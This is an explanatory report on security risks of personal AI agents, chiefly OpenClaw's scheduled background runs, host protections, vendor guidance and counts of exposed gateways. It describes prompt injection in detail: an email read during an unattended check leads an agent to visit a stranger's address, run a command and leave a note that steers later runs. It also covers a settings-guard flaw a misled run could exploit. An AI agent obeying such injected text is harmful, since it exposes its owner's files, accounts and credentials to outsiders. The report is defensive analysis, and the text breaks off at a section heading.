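# Security risks of AI agents that act unprompted on personal and unmanaged computers

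## How does an agent come to act without being asked?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or sending a message, and other software carries them out. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and then waits for the next question, a personal agent can go on to read its owner's mail, edit files and write to other people. Some do part of this on a timer, while the owner is asleep or at work.

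Owners often run such an agent on an unmanaged host, a computer with no security staff or central policy, such as a personal laptop, a home server or a loosely configured rented server. On a managed host, an organisation centrally controls the software, accounts, network access and logs. The difference matters most when the agent acts unprompted. A company may have someone responsible for noticing when a program contacts a strange address at night, but nobody has that job for a personal laptop.

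### The parts of an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. The agent runtime is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a schedule. A tool is a function that the model can call by name, such as one that runs a shell command or fetches a web page. When the model replies to a prompt with a tool call, the runtime executes the call, adds the result to the text and sends all of it back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model replies without calling a tool, which ends the run. So one short request can lead to dozens of actions that the owner never spelled out.

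Models keep nothing from one session to the next, so runtimes store information on disk. A memory file is a local file where the agent keeps notes or instructions to reread in later sessions. Most of the public evidence on personal agents comes from OpenClaw, a runtime that stores a long-term memory file, daily notes, two workspace configuration files and a database of past conversations, according to GoDaddy's *how does openclaw work*. A skill is an add-on that gives an agent instructions, and sometimes code, for carrying out a task.

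Prompt injection is text in something the agent reads that the model follows as if the agent's owner had written it. It works because the owner's request and a stranger's email reach the model as one continuous text, with nothing that reliably separates instructions from other content. Two common defences limit what a misled agent can do. A sandbox is a restricted environment, such as a container or virtual machine, meant to keep a program away from the rest of the computer. Outbound filtering limits which outside addresses a machine or program may contact.

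### OpenClaw and its gateway

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw on November 24, 2025, under the name Warelay. The free, open-source program was later called CLAWDIS, Clawdbot and Moltbot before it became OpenClaw on January 30, 2026, so early security reports about Clawdbot or Moltbot concern the same software. By March 2, 2026, the project had 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. A star is a bookmark and a fork is a copy of the code, so neither shows that anybody is running the agent. Tencent and Z.ai, two Chinese technology companies, announced services based on it. Steinberger said in February 2026 that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. The foundation released version 2.0, officially v2026.8.1, on August 30.

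OpenClaw centres on the gateway, an always-on process that receives messages, starts runs and passes on the model's commands. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, each computer runs one gateway, which holds the connections to every messaging service the owner has linked, such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and iMessage. The owner's apps also connect to the gateway, as do "nodes", other devices that offer the agent functions such as a camera, screen recording or location. By default, the gateway accepts connections only from programs on its own computer. The operating system's service manager can restart it automatically to keep the agent available.

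OpenClaw's files, passwords and commands are on the owner's machine, but the model usually is not, so the common description of OpenClaw as running locally is only half true. Unless the owner has installed a local model, every step of every run sends text over the internet to a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI and gets text back.

### What starts a background run

A background run is a run of the agent started by a timer or an event, not by a message from its owner. The model has no clock and does no thinking between messages, so timed runs depend on a scheduler. OpenClaw's *How automations work* explains that this scheduler is part of the gateway process. It keeps its jobs and their history in a local database, so a restart does not lose them. When a job comes due, the gateway sends the model a stored message. Scheduled jobs do not run while the gateway is off.

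OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* lists five ways to trigger a job. Three depend on time: a single moment ("in 20 minutes"), a fixed interval, and a cron expression, the Unix notation for patterns such as "weekdays at seven". The fourth triggers the job when a command that the gateway has been watching ends. In the fifth, a command keeps running and the gateway starts the agent when new lines appear in its output, such as an error in a log. Outside services can also start runs, and OpenClaw's *Automation* includes authenticated web requests and new email among the triggers.

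A finished command can also start the agent in ordinary use. Suppose the owner asks for a large download, the agent starts it in the background, and the conversation stops. When the download ends an hour later, the gateway gives the model another turn in the same conversation. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, these follow-ups need no timer and work even when the owner has no periodic check, so the agent can still start after the owner turns off the schedule.

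Some jobs run a fixed shell command directly on the gateway's computer without involving a model. According to OpenClaw's *Automation payloads*, the rules governing the agent's own commands, including approval prompts, do not apply to these shell jobs, and only someone with administrator rights over the gateway may create them. Jobs that do call the model run either in an existing conversation, with its history, or in an isolated session that starts fresh. In isolated runs, OpenClaw tells the model that "no one is present to clarify or approve" and that its final reply must be the finished work. If a command still needs permission, the run waits for the owner's decision. If the owner picks "Always allow", later runs of that job proceed without asking again.

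The agent can also propose a job itself. When someone makes much the same request several times, OpenClaw has the agent offer to schedule it, restate the plan in plain words and wait for a yes. The agent then creates the job and immediately runs it once as a test. These steps are instructions in the model's prompt, so they depend on the model following them, although the ordinary tool permissions still apply. Stream jobs get a firmer check if the owner has set command execution to ask every time. OpenClaw then doesn't save a stream job until the owner approves that specific watcher, and the approval request includes a warning that the watcher will keep running after the conversation ends and restart itself after interruptions. Installations that let the agent run commands unattended skip this approval.

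### The heartbeat and the "Proactive check"

The best-known background run is the scheduled check, in which the agent regularly looks for things that need attention. OpenClaw called it the heartbeat. In the version OpenClaw documented in spring 2026, it was on by default and ran every 30 minutes, or every hour for owners who connected through certain Anthropic logins. The gateway sent the model a standard instruction to read a file named HEARTBEAT.md if one existed, follow it strictly, and not revive old tasks from earlier chats. If nothing needed attention, the model was to reply with a set code word.

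HEARTBEAT.md was a plain-text checklist: scan the inboxes for anything urgent, look at the calendar, say hello if it is daytime and nothing else is pending. The agent could rewrite the file if the owner told it to. The gateway skipped the run if the file was empty, which saved the cost of a model call. But if the file was missing, the run went ahead and the model decided for itself what to do, so an owner who deleted the file to stop the heartbeat made it less constrained instead.

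Two design details matter for security. First, the gateway delivered the timer's instruction as a user message, just as it delivered the owner's requests, although the model's standing instructions did explain heartbeats. Second, the run was designed to be quiet. When a reply began or ended with the code word, the gateway dropped the reply, including up to 300 characters besides the code word. The web chat hid these exchanges from its history, though the transcript could still contain them. Under the default settings at the time, even alerts were not sent to an outside messaging app until the owner chose a destination.

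Each heartbeat also sent the main conversation to the model provider. OpenClaw estimated the full history at roughly 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for a run in a fresh session. If that estimate is right, 48 runs a day would send about 4.8 million tokens of the owner's conversation, most of it repeated.

In late 2026 OpenClaw retired the heartbeat as a separate mechanism. As late as October, OpenClaw still described it as a system-owned monitor that owners could not edit with the ordinary job commands. Now setup creates one ordinary job named "Proactive check". By default it runs every 30 minutes in the agent's main conversation, waits until the agent is idle, and sends anything worth reporting to the owner as a direct message. A private note attached to the job, which OpenClaw calls scratch, replaces HEARTBEAT.md. As with HEARTBEAT.md,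 the run is skipped if the scratch is explicitly empty, but not if it is missing.

The change gives owners more control. OpenClaw creates the job only once, and a restart doesn't overwrite the owner's edits or bring back a job the owner has deleted. Upgrading converts existing monitors and leaves disabled ones disabled. Someone who accepts the standard setup still agrees to up to 48 runs a day without writing any instructions.

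Other personal agents also offer scheduled runs. Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, has a heartbeat command and a separate scheduler. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* credits the idea to a similar command in a third agent, Prime-Agent. The Hermes heartbeat works much like OpenClaw's. It runs only when the conversation is idle, reaches the model as an ordinary user message, and produces no message if there is nothing to report. It can run as often as every 60 seconds, but the owner has to type the command and supply the instruction. For the separate scheduler, Nous Research gives examples such as checking a server every two hours or summarising new feed items every hour. Nous Research's *Automation Templates* adds runs triggered by a GitHub event or a call from another service. Scheduled runs are therefore a general feature of this kind of software, but on this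 evidence only OpenClaw's setup switches on a check for everybody.

### One quiet run, counted

The following example run has invented contents but is based on the documented defaults. The agent runs on a home laptop and uses a model from an outside provider. Its checklist has two items: look for urgent mail, and check whether the school has changed its term calendar.

| Step | What happens | Outside requests | Disk writes |
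|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The timer fires. The gateway confirms that the agent is idle and the checklist is not blank. | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | The gateway sends the instruction, the checklist and the conversation so far to the model provider. The model replies with a call to the mail tool. | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | The mail tool fetches new messages from the mail server. | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | The gateway sends the messages to the provider. The model replies with a call to open the school's calendar page. | 1 | 0 |
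| 5 | The web tool fetches the page. | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | The gateway sends the page's text to the provider. The model replies with a call to write a note. | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | The file tool adds a line to the day's notes: calendar unchanged. | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | The gateway sends confirmation of the write to the provider. The model replies that it has nothing to report. | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | The gateway suppresses the reply, saves the conversation and records the run in the job history. | 0 | 2 |
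| Total | | 6 | 3 |

At 30-minute intervals, the agent runs 48 times a day and makes 288 outside requests and 144 writes. It sends 192 of the requests to the model provider, 48 to the mail server and 48 to the school's website. The owner sees no message from any of these runs.

These figures are rough, and the real ones could be much lower or higher. Software often reuses one network connection for several requests, which would reduce the six requests to three connections per run, or 144 a day. A laptop that sleeps for eight hours misses 16 of the 48 runs, and a busy agent postpones others. On the other hand, a database may access the disk several times to save one record, and a ten-line checklist would produce far more traffic than a two-line one. The count also excludes the connections that the gateway keeps open to messaging services all day.

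Even at this modest scale, the model reads other people's text 96 times a day with nobody watching, half the time from mail and half the time from a web page. The check also runs in the main conversation, so some of that text can still be in the model's context when the owner next types a request.

### Three meanings of "unprompted"

No message from the owner triggers any of those 48 runs, so they are unprompted in the mildest sense of the word. In each one, the model responds to a stored instruction that the owner wrote, confirmed, or accepted with the default setup, perhaps months earlier. The owner can end the runs by deleting the job. Such runs are also weak evidence that an agent takes initiative. *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study of live OpenClaw agents, found that the agents rarely used their schedules unless someone told them to.

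The note in step 7 is unprompted in another way. The checklist mentioned mail and a calendar but not writing anything down, so the model chose that step itself. The choice was harmless and arguably helpful, and an agent that never made such choices would be of little use, since people delegate a task so they don't have to specify every step. But the same freedom lets an agent take steps the owner would have refused. The agent also has this freedom in runs the owner starts by hand, so turning off the timer does not remove it.

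Suppose one of the messages fetched in step 3 had contained a sentence aimed at the agent, and the model had then opened a web address given in that sentence. An outsider would have caused this step through prompt injection, though in the job history it might look just like the visit to the school's website. The remedy would also be different, because better judgement about the owner's wishes does not help much if the model has mistaken somebody else's wishes for the owner's.

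The three meanings can overlap in a single run, and some cases are hard to classify. When an arriving email starts a run, an outsider has picked the moment, but the run still counts as scheduled because the owner set up the trigger. It becomes the outsider's doing only if the email's text then steers the agent. An agent can also shape its own schedule. OpenClaw lets a recurring job propose the time of its next check, within limits the owner has set. The agent can also rewrite the scratch that the next run will read, so a step the model chose in one run can become part of the stored instruction for the next.

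An experimental OpenClaw feature called inferred commitments picked out follow-ups from ordinary conversation and delivered them through the heartbeat, without being asked to schedule anything. OpenClaw's developers removed the feature in v2026.8.1 and now tell owners to create an explicit job if they want a reminder.

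## What protects a managed company machine that a personal one lacks?

Suppose one of the emails in the school-calendar run contained an instruction aimed at the agent, and the model followed it, opened the address in the email, ran a command it found there and left a note for later runs. On a home laptop, very little would block these actions. A well-run company machine has several safeguards against them, most of which companies adopted long before agents existed, to limit the damage from careless employees and ordinary malware.

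Microsoft listed many of these obstacles in its February 2026 guidance on OpenClaw. The guidance is for companies and contains no measurements of home computers, so the comparison with personal machines is an inference from the usual default settings of Windows, macOS and rented Linux servers. A careful owner can make a machine much more secure than those defaults do.

### Accounts and credentials

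An agent can do whatever the account it runs under can do. On a personal laptop this is normally the owner's account, so a command from the model can open tax returns and scanned passports. A separate low-privilege account would block those reads. The agent's actions would also appear under that account's name, so someone checking later could tell whether the owner or the agent had opened a file. The common operating systems let owners create such an account for free, but probably few do. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* recommends one mainly for computers that several people share.

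Online accounts are harder for a home user to protect. Microsoft wants each agent to have a dedicated identity with as few permissions as possible. A company can arrange that, for instance by giving an agent a mailbox that receives only supplier invoices. But people install a personal assistant to read their own mail, which a new mailbox would not contain, so a home user who adopted this protection in full would lose much of the agent's usefulness. Shea-Blymyer, a researcher interviewed by Fortune (2026), said the fundamental tension in such systems is that more access makes them both more interesting and more dangerous.

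Short-lived credentials limit the damage after a theft. If an agent is tricked into sending a stranger a login token that expires in ten minutes, the stranger has at most ten minutes to use it. OpenClaw uses such credentials for its cloud workers, which are temporary rented machines that do a session's coding work. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, each job gets new credentials that last ten minutes, and the worker holds no long-lived keys to a model provider, GitHub or a cloud account.

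An ordinary home installation's state directory can hold WhatsApp credentials, chat-bot tokens, model logins and the refresh tokens that renew expired logins, because the agent runs at night when nobody is there to type a password. Companies can also refuse sign-ins from unfamiliar devices, and some consumer services do this to a limited extent. None of this stops a misled agent from using a still-valid token itself.

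### Software approval and outbound filtering

Many companies block programs they have not approved, which could stop a background run from fetching and installing a new tool. Microsoft regards installing a skill as essentially installing privileged code, and warns that a permissive setup may let the agent install one without human approval. It advises companies to restrict where skills come from, keep them at approved versions and review updates.

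Windows and macOS have a weaker version of this protection, which warns about some downloaded applications from unknown publishers. The owner can click past the warning, and a script that the agent runs from its own shell may never trigger it. Even strict approval does not cover a skill made only of written instructions, because it controls only which programs may run.

Outbound filtering is more directly relevant to the example. A filter that allowed only the model provider, the mail server and the school's website would let the school-calendar job run but block the visit to the stranger's address. The blocked attempt would also be a warning sign. Microsoft recommends limiting agent hosts to known destinations.

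Home routers and built-in firewalls mostly block uninvited connections from outside and let nearly all outbound traffic through. An owner can add an outbound filter, but a short list of allowed addresses would constantly obstruct an agent that needs most of the web for general research. The filter also cannot stop data from leaving by a permitted route, such as an email from the owner's own account.

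### Monitoring and logs

Endpoint monitoring software records which programs start, what they launch and where they connect, and raises an alert when the pattern looks suspicious. In the example, it could show the gateway starting a shell and the shell starting a download tool while the owner slept. Microsoft published queries for detecting such events.

Personal computers usually have antivirus software, which mainly looks for known malicious files and behaviour. An agent sending mail with its owner's login may match neither. Company tools can struggle with this too. Microsoft warns that an attacker using an agent's valid credentials often looks like legitimate automation. The larger difference is probably that a company with a security team has someone whose job is to read alerts, while an alert on a home laptop may appear when nobody is there to see it.

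If a company copies records to a central log off the machine as events happen, a compromised agent cannot easily rewrite them, and an investigator can work out which run went wrong. OpenClaw keeps transcripts and a job history, and OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026), the release notes for version 2.0, lists new audit entries for approvals, tool decisions and outgoing messages. But a home installation keeps these records on the same computer as the agent. By default, the agent's commands run under the same account as the gateway, so a misled agent could presumably alter or delete them.

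These records are also worth stealing. OpenClaw removes recognisable secrets from logs and transcripts, and owners cannot turn this off, but its developers warn that transcripts can still include pasted secrets, file contents and command output.

### Patching and rebuilding

Patching can protect background runs, as a past flaw in OpenClaw shows. OSV (2026), a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in OpenClaw's guard on the model's changes to the gateway's settings. The guard blocked only changes on a list, so a harmful change that the developers had not thought of could get through. Version 2026.4.23 fixed this by allowing only a short list of changes. Until owners updated, a misled run might have loosened the settings for every run after it.

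A company can push updates to all its machines. At home, the operating system and browser usually update themselves, but the owner also has to keep the agent up to date. Before version 2.0, OpenClaw's developers shipped 106 releases in 230 days, or one every 2.2 days. The software checks for updates unless the owner disables the check, but the check doesn't install them.

Cautious owners also had a reason to delay upgrading to version 2.0. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* that the upgrade moves conversations into a database, and that an owner who later returns to an older version will not see any conversation begun after the move.

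The pace of updates is awkward for companies too. A firm that reviews every update, as Microsoft advises, would have had to finish a review every two days or fall behind on fixes. Patching also does little to prevent prompt injection, which does not depend on a bug in the gateway.

Wiping and rebuilding a machine removes what a bad agent run leaves behind, such as a changed setting, a new scheduled job or a note that steers later runs. A company can replace a virtual machine with a clean copy in minutes and can usually erase a lost laptop remotely. The owner of a personal laptop can reset it too, but will hesitate because it also holds files such as family photos or an unfinished thesis. Until the owner resets it, the changes remain.

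The agent's memory files are in its workspace, so restoring a backup made after the bad run puts the stranger's note back on the clean machine. The owner needs a backup from before that run, which is hard to identify without good logs.

### Four settings compared

Company machines differ from one another as much as they differ from home laptops. The table gives the usual case in each setting, but exceptions are easy to find.

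| | Personal laptop | Loosely configured rented server | Employee laptop, unapproved agent | Isolated company virtual machine, dedicated accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate low-privilege account | Rarely; the agent uses the owner's | Rarely; often runs as administrator | No; the agent uses the employee's | Yes |
| Short-lived credentials | Rarely | Rarely; lasting keys in files | For some company logins | Yes, where services offer them |
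| Software approval | Warnings the owner can dismiss | None | Often, but the agent got past it | Yes |
| Endpoint monitoring | Antivirus; nobody on watch | Usually none | Yes, perhaps not set up to spot agents | Yes |
| Outbound filtering | No | No | Partial; mostly known bad sites | Yes, a short list of destinations |
| Central logs | No | No | For the laptop, not the agent's transcripts | Yes |
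| Patching | Automatic for the system, up to the owner for the agent | Often up to the owner for both | Central for the system, up to the employee for the agent | Central for both |
| Wipe and rebuild | Possible but painful | Easy | Yes, through the IT department | Easy and planned |
| What a misled run can reach | The owner's files, accounts and home network | Whatever the owner has connected | The employee's files and company systems | Data and accounts meant for the agent |

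The rented server does worst on most rows of the table, but it may be a safer place for an agent than the laptop. If the owner has connected only a spare mailbox, an attacker who misleads the agent can steal little, and the owner can replace the server without losing anything else. That advantage disappears if the owner links a main email account to save time.

An employee's work laptop has more protection than a home computer, but a misled agent on it may also reach customer records or source code. The company's controls attribute everything done under the employee's login to the employee, and the security team does not know that an agent is there.

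A ban may not prevent this. Lin (2026) wrote in *OpenClaw Enterprise* that IT departments in most organisations ban platforms like OpenClaw by default, but gave no figures and was announcing a product for companies that want an alternative to a ban. Seri, of the security company Zafran, admitted to Fortune that there was little chance of squashing users' curiosity about OpenClaw. If Seri is right, a ban will lead some employees to run unapproved agents on ordinary laptops instead of in pilot projects.

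### Microsoft's advice

Microsoft distinguishes managed agent platforms from self-hosted runtimes such as OpenClaw. On a managed platform, the software and its updates are under central control, so a customer's security work is mostly about which identities the agent can use, which services it can connect to and where data may go. With a self-hosted runtime, the customer is also responsible for the computer, the add-ons and everything the agent has saved. Microsoft tells customers to assume that an agent able to browse and install extensions will eventually process malicious input, and to prioritize containment and recovery over prevention.

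Microsoft therefore treats OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and considers it unsuitable for a standard personal or enterprise workstation. The word "enterprise" matters here. In Microsoft's view, ordinary company management is not enough, and an employee's everyday laptop fails along with the one at home. For organisations that still want to evaluate OpenClaw, Microsoft sets a minimum:

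1. Run it only in a dedicated virtual machine or on a separate computer that nobody uses for daily work.
2. Give it accounts, tokens and data that exist only for its task, keep sensitive data away from it, and change the credentials regularly.
3. Review its saved instructions for unexpected rules, newly trusted sources and changes in behaviour.
4. Back up its state so that a rebuild is quick.
5. Reinstall it regularly, and immediately if it behaves strangely.

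Microsoft warns that a backup of the whole state directory includes the credentials. This makes restoring easier, but it also gives the logins to anyone who obtains the backup. A backup of the workspace alone leaves the credentials out.

None of these steps requires a security department, and an owner with a spare laptop could complete most of them in an afternoon. The rule about data is harder to follow, because an assistant without access to sensitive information cannot do much with its owner's mail.

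Microsoft has a commercial interest in this guidance because it sells most of the tools recommended for companies. It also describes its main attack scenario as plausible, not as a case it investigated. Sophos, another security vendor, reached almost the same conclusion, calling OpenClaw a research project that people can run "safely" (Sophos's quotation marks) only in a disposable sandbox without sensitive data. Neither company measured how often harm occurs when agents run on ordinary workstations. Their advice is based on what a misled agent could reach, and the software's design supports their assessment of that access.

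### OpenClaw's position

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* instead assumes that each gateway serves one trusted owner or a team whose members trust one another. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its powers, and people who do not trust each other need separate gateways. If several people at home have agents on one gateway, any agent running outside a sandbox can by default read all the other agents' conversations. This may surprise a family, but the developers, consistent with their assumption, do not count it as a vulnerability.

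OpenClaw's default settings limit who can reach the agent. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an ordinary installation accepts connections only from its own computer, most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of passing the message to the agent, and group chats have to be on an allowlist. The developers note that container images accept connections more widely by default, so their owners need to set up authentication, and that a few workplace channels treat every member of the workspace as trusted. The developers say that owners who keep the defaults are "in good shape".

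The defaults are much looser about what the agent may do. It can run shell commands on the gateway's computer without asking, which OpenClaw's developers call "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". They also close reports of successful prompt injection unless the attacker also got past a policy, a login check or a sandbox.

There is a reasonable case for this, though it can look like an excuse. The gateway's developers can fix a broken login check, but prompt injection is a weakness of language models in general, and another demonstration of it gives them little to fix. They also don't claim that the model is reliable. Their advice is to decide who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and finally to "assume the model can be manipulated" and limit the damage. They rated the flaw in the settings guard as high severity even though only the owner could reach the affected function,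 because under their rules the model is "not a trusted principal".

Pairing codes and allowlists control who can message the agent, but nobody messages it in the school-calendar run. The agent fetches the stranger's email itself, so the stranger never needs a pairing code. Safety in a background run like this depends mostly on limiting the damage, and the default settings offer the least protection there.

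Owners can tighten an agent's settings. In May 2026 OpenClaw's developers offered a "hardened baseline" that denies the agent shell commands, file access and automation tools, though they conceded that no setup is perfectly secure. Those settings would have prevented the agent from running the stranger's command, but also from writing its harmless note about the school calendar.

### Version 2.0 and later

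Version 2.0, released in August 2026, tightened many of the controls. Pogorelec reported that setup now stops a network installation that would expose OpenClaw without authentication. An owner can see which standing permissions a recurring job has and how often it has used them, and can revoke them. An approval for a script no longer applies if the script's contents change. New permission modes can limit a conversation to read-only access or to its workspace, but existing conversations keep their old permissions until someone chooses a mode.

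Sandboxing, however, "remains off by default", as TechSpot noted at the time. OpenClaw's developers confirm this and explain that the software comes set up as a personal assistant for one trusted operator. The default deprives unattended runs of real protection, because commands in the standard Docker or Podman sandbox have no network access, cannot change the system's files and run without administrator rights. A home user who turned sandboxing on would get something close to a low-privilege account and a strict outbound filter, at least for those commands.

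OpenClaw's developers also describe a mode called "non-main", which sandboxes every session except the main one. This mode would apparently leave the Proactive check outside the sandbox, since that check normally runs in the main conversation.

Before version 2.0, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, criticized OpenClaw for keeping tokens and keys in unencrypted files. It recommended using the operating system's keychain, a protected store for passwords. Version 2.0 added a Secret Store, but OpenClaw acknowledges in its release notes that the stored values "are not encrypted at rest" and depend on file permissions for protection.

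Full-disk encryption protects the files on a stolen laptop that is switched off, and OpenClaw's developers recommend it. It does nothing against a malicious program running under the owner's account, which can read OpenClaw's store of secrets. Encrypting the store would help only partly, because a gateway that works at night has to be able to unlock its secrets when nobody is present. A keychain can still make it harder for other programs to request them. Owners can also keep secrets in 1Password or HashiCorp Vault and have OpenClaw refer to them there.

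Version 2.0 does more to keep secrets from the model. The owner can mark a value as protected, and the gateway then inserts it into a web request to an approved address without showing it to the model, so instructions in a stranger's email cannot make the model reveal it. This protection covers only encrypted web requests from commands that run on the gateway's own computer and respect its proxy settings, not requests from containers or remote devices. Values that the owner has made readable to the agent are not protected, and a command that receives one can still print it or send it elsewhere.

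The easier setup searches the computer for existing ChatGPT or Claude logins, API keys and local models, and tests the owner's choice before saving it. This spares beginners a tedious step, and it gives access to a model, not to the owner's mail. But it also steers them towards credentials they already use for other things, while Microsoft advises creating separate ones.

In September 2026 the developers' documentation still listed sandboxing as off by default, and the summary of OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) mentions full backups but no change to sandboxing or encryption. The OpenClaw Enterprise platform that Lin announced is for organisations and had not reached version 1.0. Home users have one command that shows whether the agent's tools run in a sandbox and another that flags risky settings. But they have to know the commands exist and understand the output, and Shea-Blymyer told Fortune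 in February that most average users were unlikely to fully understand these security problems.

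## How can outsiders reach an agent that runs at home?

The stranger in the school-calendar example never connected to the owner's laptop. But the gateway also accepts connections, and an outsider who can connect to it and pass for the owner doesn't need to fool the model. By default, the gateway listens only on the loopback address, which other computers can't reach. Yet by the end of January 2026, one scan had found more than 21,000 agents whose control interface was open to anyone on the internet.

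### How a local program becomes reachable

Some owners exposed their agents without meaning to. OpenClaw's standard Docker configuration has the gateway accept connections from the wider network, because a gateway that accepted them only from inside its own container would be unreachable even from the owner's browser. At home, this usually lets in only other devices on the same Wi-Fi, since the router blocks outside connections. On a rented server with a public address and no firewall, it can let anyone on the internet connect. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, which compares one security company's claims with OpenClaw's code, notes that the gateway refuses to start in this mode without a token or password. However, the developers tightened that check only on January 26, and 78% of the exposed instances that the company found in February still carried one of the software's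 two earlier names.

The owner of a rented server has to connect to it remotely. According to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, OpenClaw's developers recommend an SSH tunnel, an encrypted link that makes the gateway appear to be on the owner's own computer. Opening the gateway to the internet is quicker and seems to work just as well. Drawing on earlier research on security software, Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) argue in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* that many owners leave such settings in place because they don't recognise the danger, can't find clear instructions, or can't follow the ones they find.

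A reverse proxy can expose the gateway to outsiders even when the local-only default is unchanged. The proxy is a program that receives requests from the internet and passes them to another program, often on the same machine, so to the gateway they can all appear to come from the loopback address. According to Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched*, OpenClaw at the time accepted local connections without a login, so a carelessly configured proxy gave every visitor the owner's access. The researcher Jamieson O'Reilly obtained API keys, chat-bot tokens and months of conversations from exposed installations, and could run commands as administrator. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation that catalogues attacks, dates what seems to be the same discovery to January 25. In MITRE's account, the administrator access was inside a container, which gives much less control than access to the whole machine.

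### Who counted what

Companies such as Censys and Shodan regularly contact public internet addresses and store the replies. Exposed OpenClaw instances are counted by searching those replies for features specific to the software, and the count depends heavily on the search. Censys looked for the titles that the control page had under OpenClaw's two earlier names. SecurityScorecard, a security-rating company, matched the page's browser icon, along with certificates and domain names. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) used Censys's own label for the software and included only machines that had replied since the day before.

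Several of the best-known figures reached the public second-hand. Kaspersky credits the first to a Shodan user called @fmdz387. Conscia reports a separate study by the researcher Maor Dayan. Penligent and Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, repeat totals from SecurityScorecard. Simonovich (2026), a researcher at the network-security company Cato Networks, quotes Shodan. The figure of half a million comes from a Censys search that Etay Maor, also of Cato Networks, ran during an interview with VentureBeat.

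| Date in 2026 | Figure | Origin | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | Nearly 1,000 | @fmdz387, reported by Kaspersky | Installations said to have no authentication |
| January 31 | 21,639 | Censys | Control pages, most still asking for a token |
| February 9 | 28,663 and 40,214 | SecurityScorecard, reported by *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* | Addresses and instances |
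| February | 42,900 | SecurityScorecard, reported by Penligent | Addresses |
| Undated | 42,665 | Maor Dayan, reported by Conscia | Instances |
| February 12 | Over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard, reported by Constantinescu | Instances |
| February 25 | Over 45,000 | Shodan, reported by Simonovich | Instances |
| March 24 | About 500,000 | Etay Maor, reported by VentureBeat | Instances |
| March 31 | 63,070 | CyberDesserts | Machines that had just answered |

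The first row may overstate how many instances were open without a login. Censys put the total number of instances at around 1,000 early in the same week, and by the end of the week it reported that most of the instances it saw required a token. If both the row and Censys are right, hardly any of the earliest instances had a login but most of the later ones did. More likely, somebody used the phrase "without any authentication" loosely. Kaspersky's article itself later mentions only hundreds of wide-open interfaces.

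The two figures just above 42,000 come from unrelated studies. One counts instances and the other counts addresses, and a single address can host several instances. SecurityScorecard's own total then tripled within a day to 135,000, which Constantinescu called a sharp jump from counts reported the same day. Much of the jump probably came from the scan covering more of the internet, which also raises a running total. In SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, the company's Jeremy Turner attributed the growth to new users, but they can hardly have tripled the total in a day. Two weeks later, Simonovich's figure from Shodan was only a third of SecurityScorecard's 135,000.

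The half-million figure looks the weakest. One week after Maor's search, CyberDesserts searched the same company's data and found one-eighth as many instances. The two searches probably counted different things, since owners are unlikely to have taken seven in eight instances offline within a week. A search that includes every machine answering on OpenClaw's usual port, or lists one machine under several names, could produce such a gap, but it is unclear whether either explains Maor's result.

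Later writers combined the numbers in a misleading way. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes about 500,000 instances on the internet, more than 30,000 of them with material security risks and over 15,000 directly exploitable. VentureBeat had taken these three figures from three organisations, but the paper presents them as subsets of one population. The 30,000 was the security company Bitsight's count of exposed instances between January 27 and February 8, so it is an alternative estimate to the 500,000, not a part of it. The 15,000 came from SecurityScorecard and matches the 35.4% of its 42,900 addresses that it considered vulnerable.

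It is also uncertain whether exposure fell after February. CyberDesserts concluded that it had dropped by 53%, but this compares 63,070, from a search of Censys's data, with SecurityScorecard's figure of 135,000. The 63,070 is nearly three times Censys's own count from the end of January. No dated count from the second half of 2026 appears to be public. A public list described by fanweixiao in *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* has 605,904 instances, 345,097 of them in China. The list has no date or stated method and appears alongside an advertisement for a hosting service, so it cannot establish whether exposure fell.

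### From reachable to exploitable

An attacker who reaches a control interface usually finds a login page. But SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 of its first 40,214 instances as vulnerable to remote code execution, which would let an outsider run commands on the machine. It cited three flaws, all of which OpenClaw's developers had already fixed in version 2026.1.29. One worked only for somebody who had already logged in, and another only if the owner opened a malicious page. Dayan counted 5,194 verified vulnerable instances, about 12% of those Dayan found.

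There was little public evidence of mass break-ins that winter. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, assessed the malicious-page flaw on February 3 (GCVE, 2026). It knew of a demonstration but no attacks, and judged that attackers could not automate the method, although a successful attack would give them total control. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* also mentions no confirmed widespread exploitation. Criminals were still interested. Simonovich found someone offering access to the computer of a British company's chief executive for $25,000 in cryptocurrency. Simonovich considered the executive's OpenClaw assistant the most valuable part of the offer because it held private conversations, company databases and keys to a trading account.

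We can learn little about home computers from these counts. In SecurityScorecard's February data, 45% of the instances were on Alibaba Cloud and 24.5% on DigitalOcean, both of which rent out servers. CyberDesserts found about half of the March total on the Chinese clouds of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. A laptop behind a home router would rarely appear in such a scan. A rented server also drops out of the count when its owner closes the port, but the agent keeps all its permissions and any database on the server is still there.

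### Two attacks through the owner's browser

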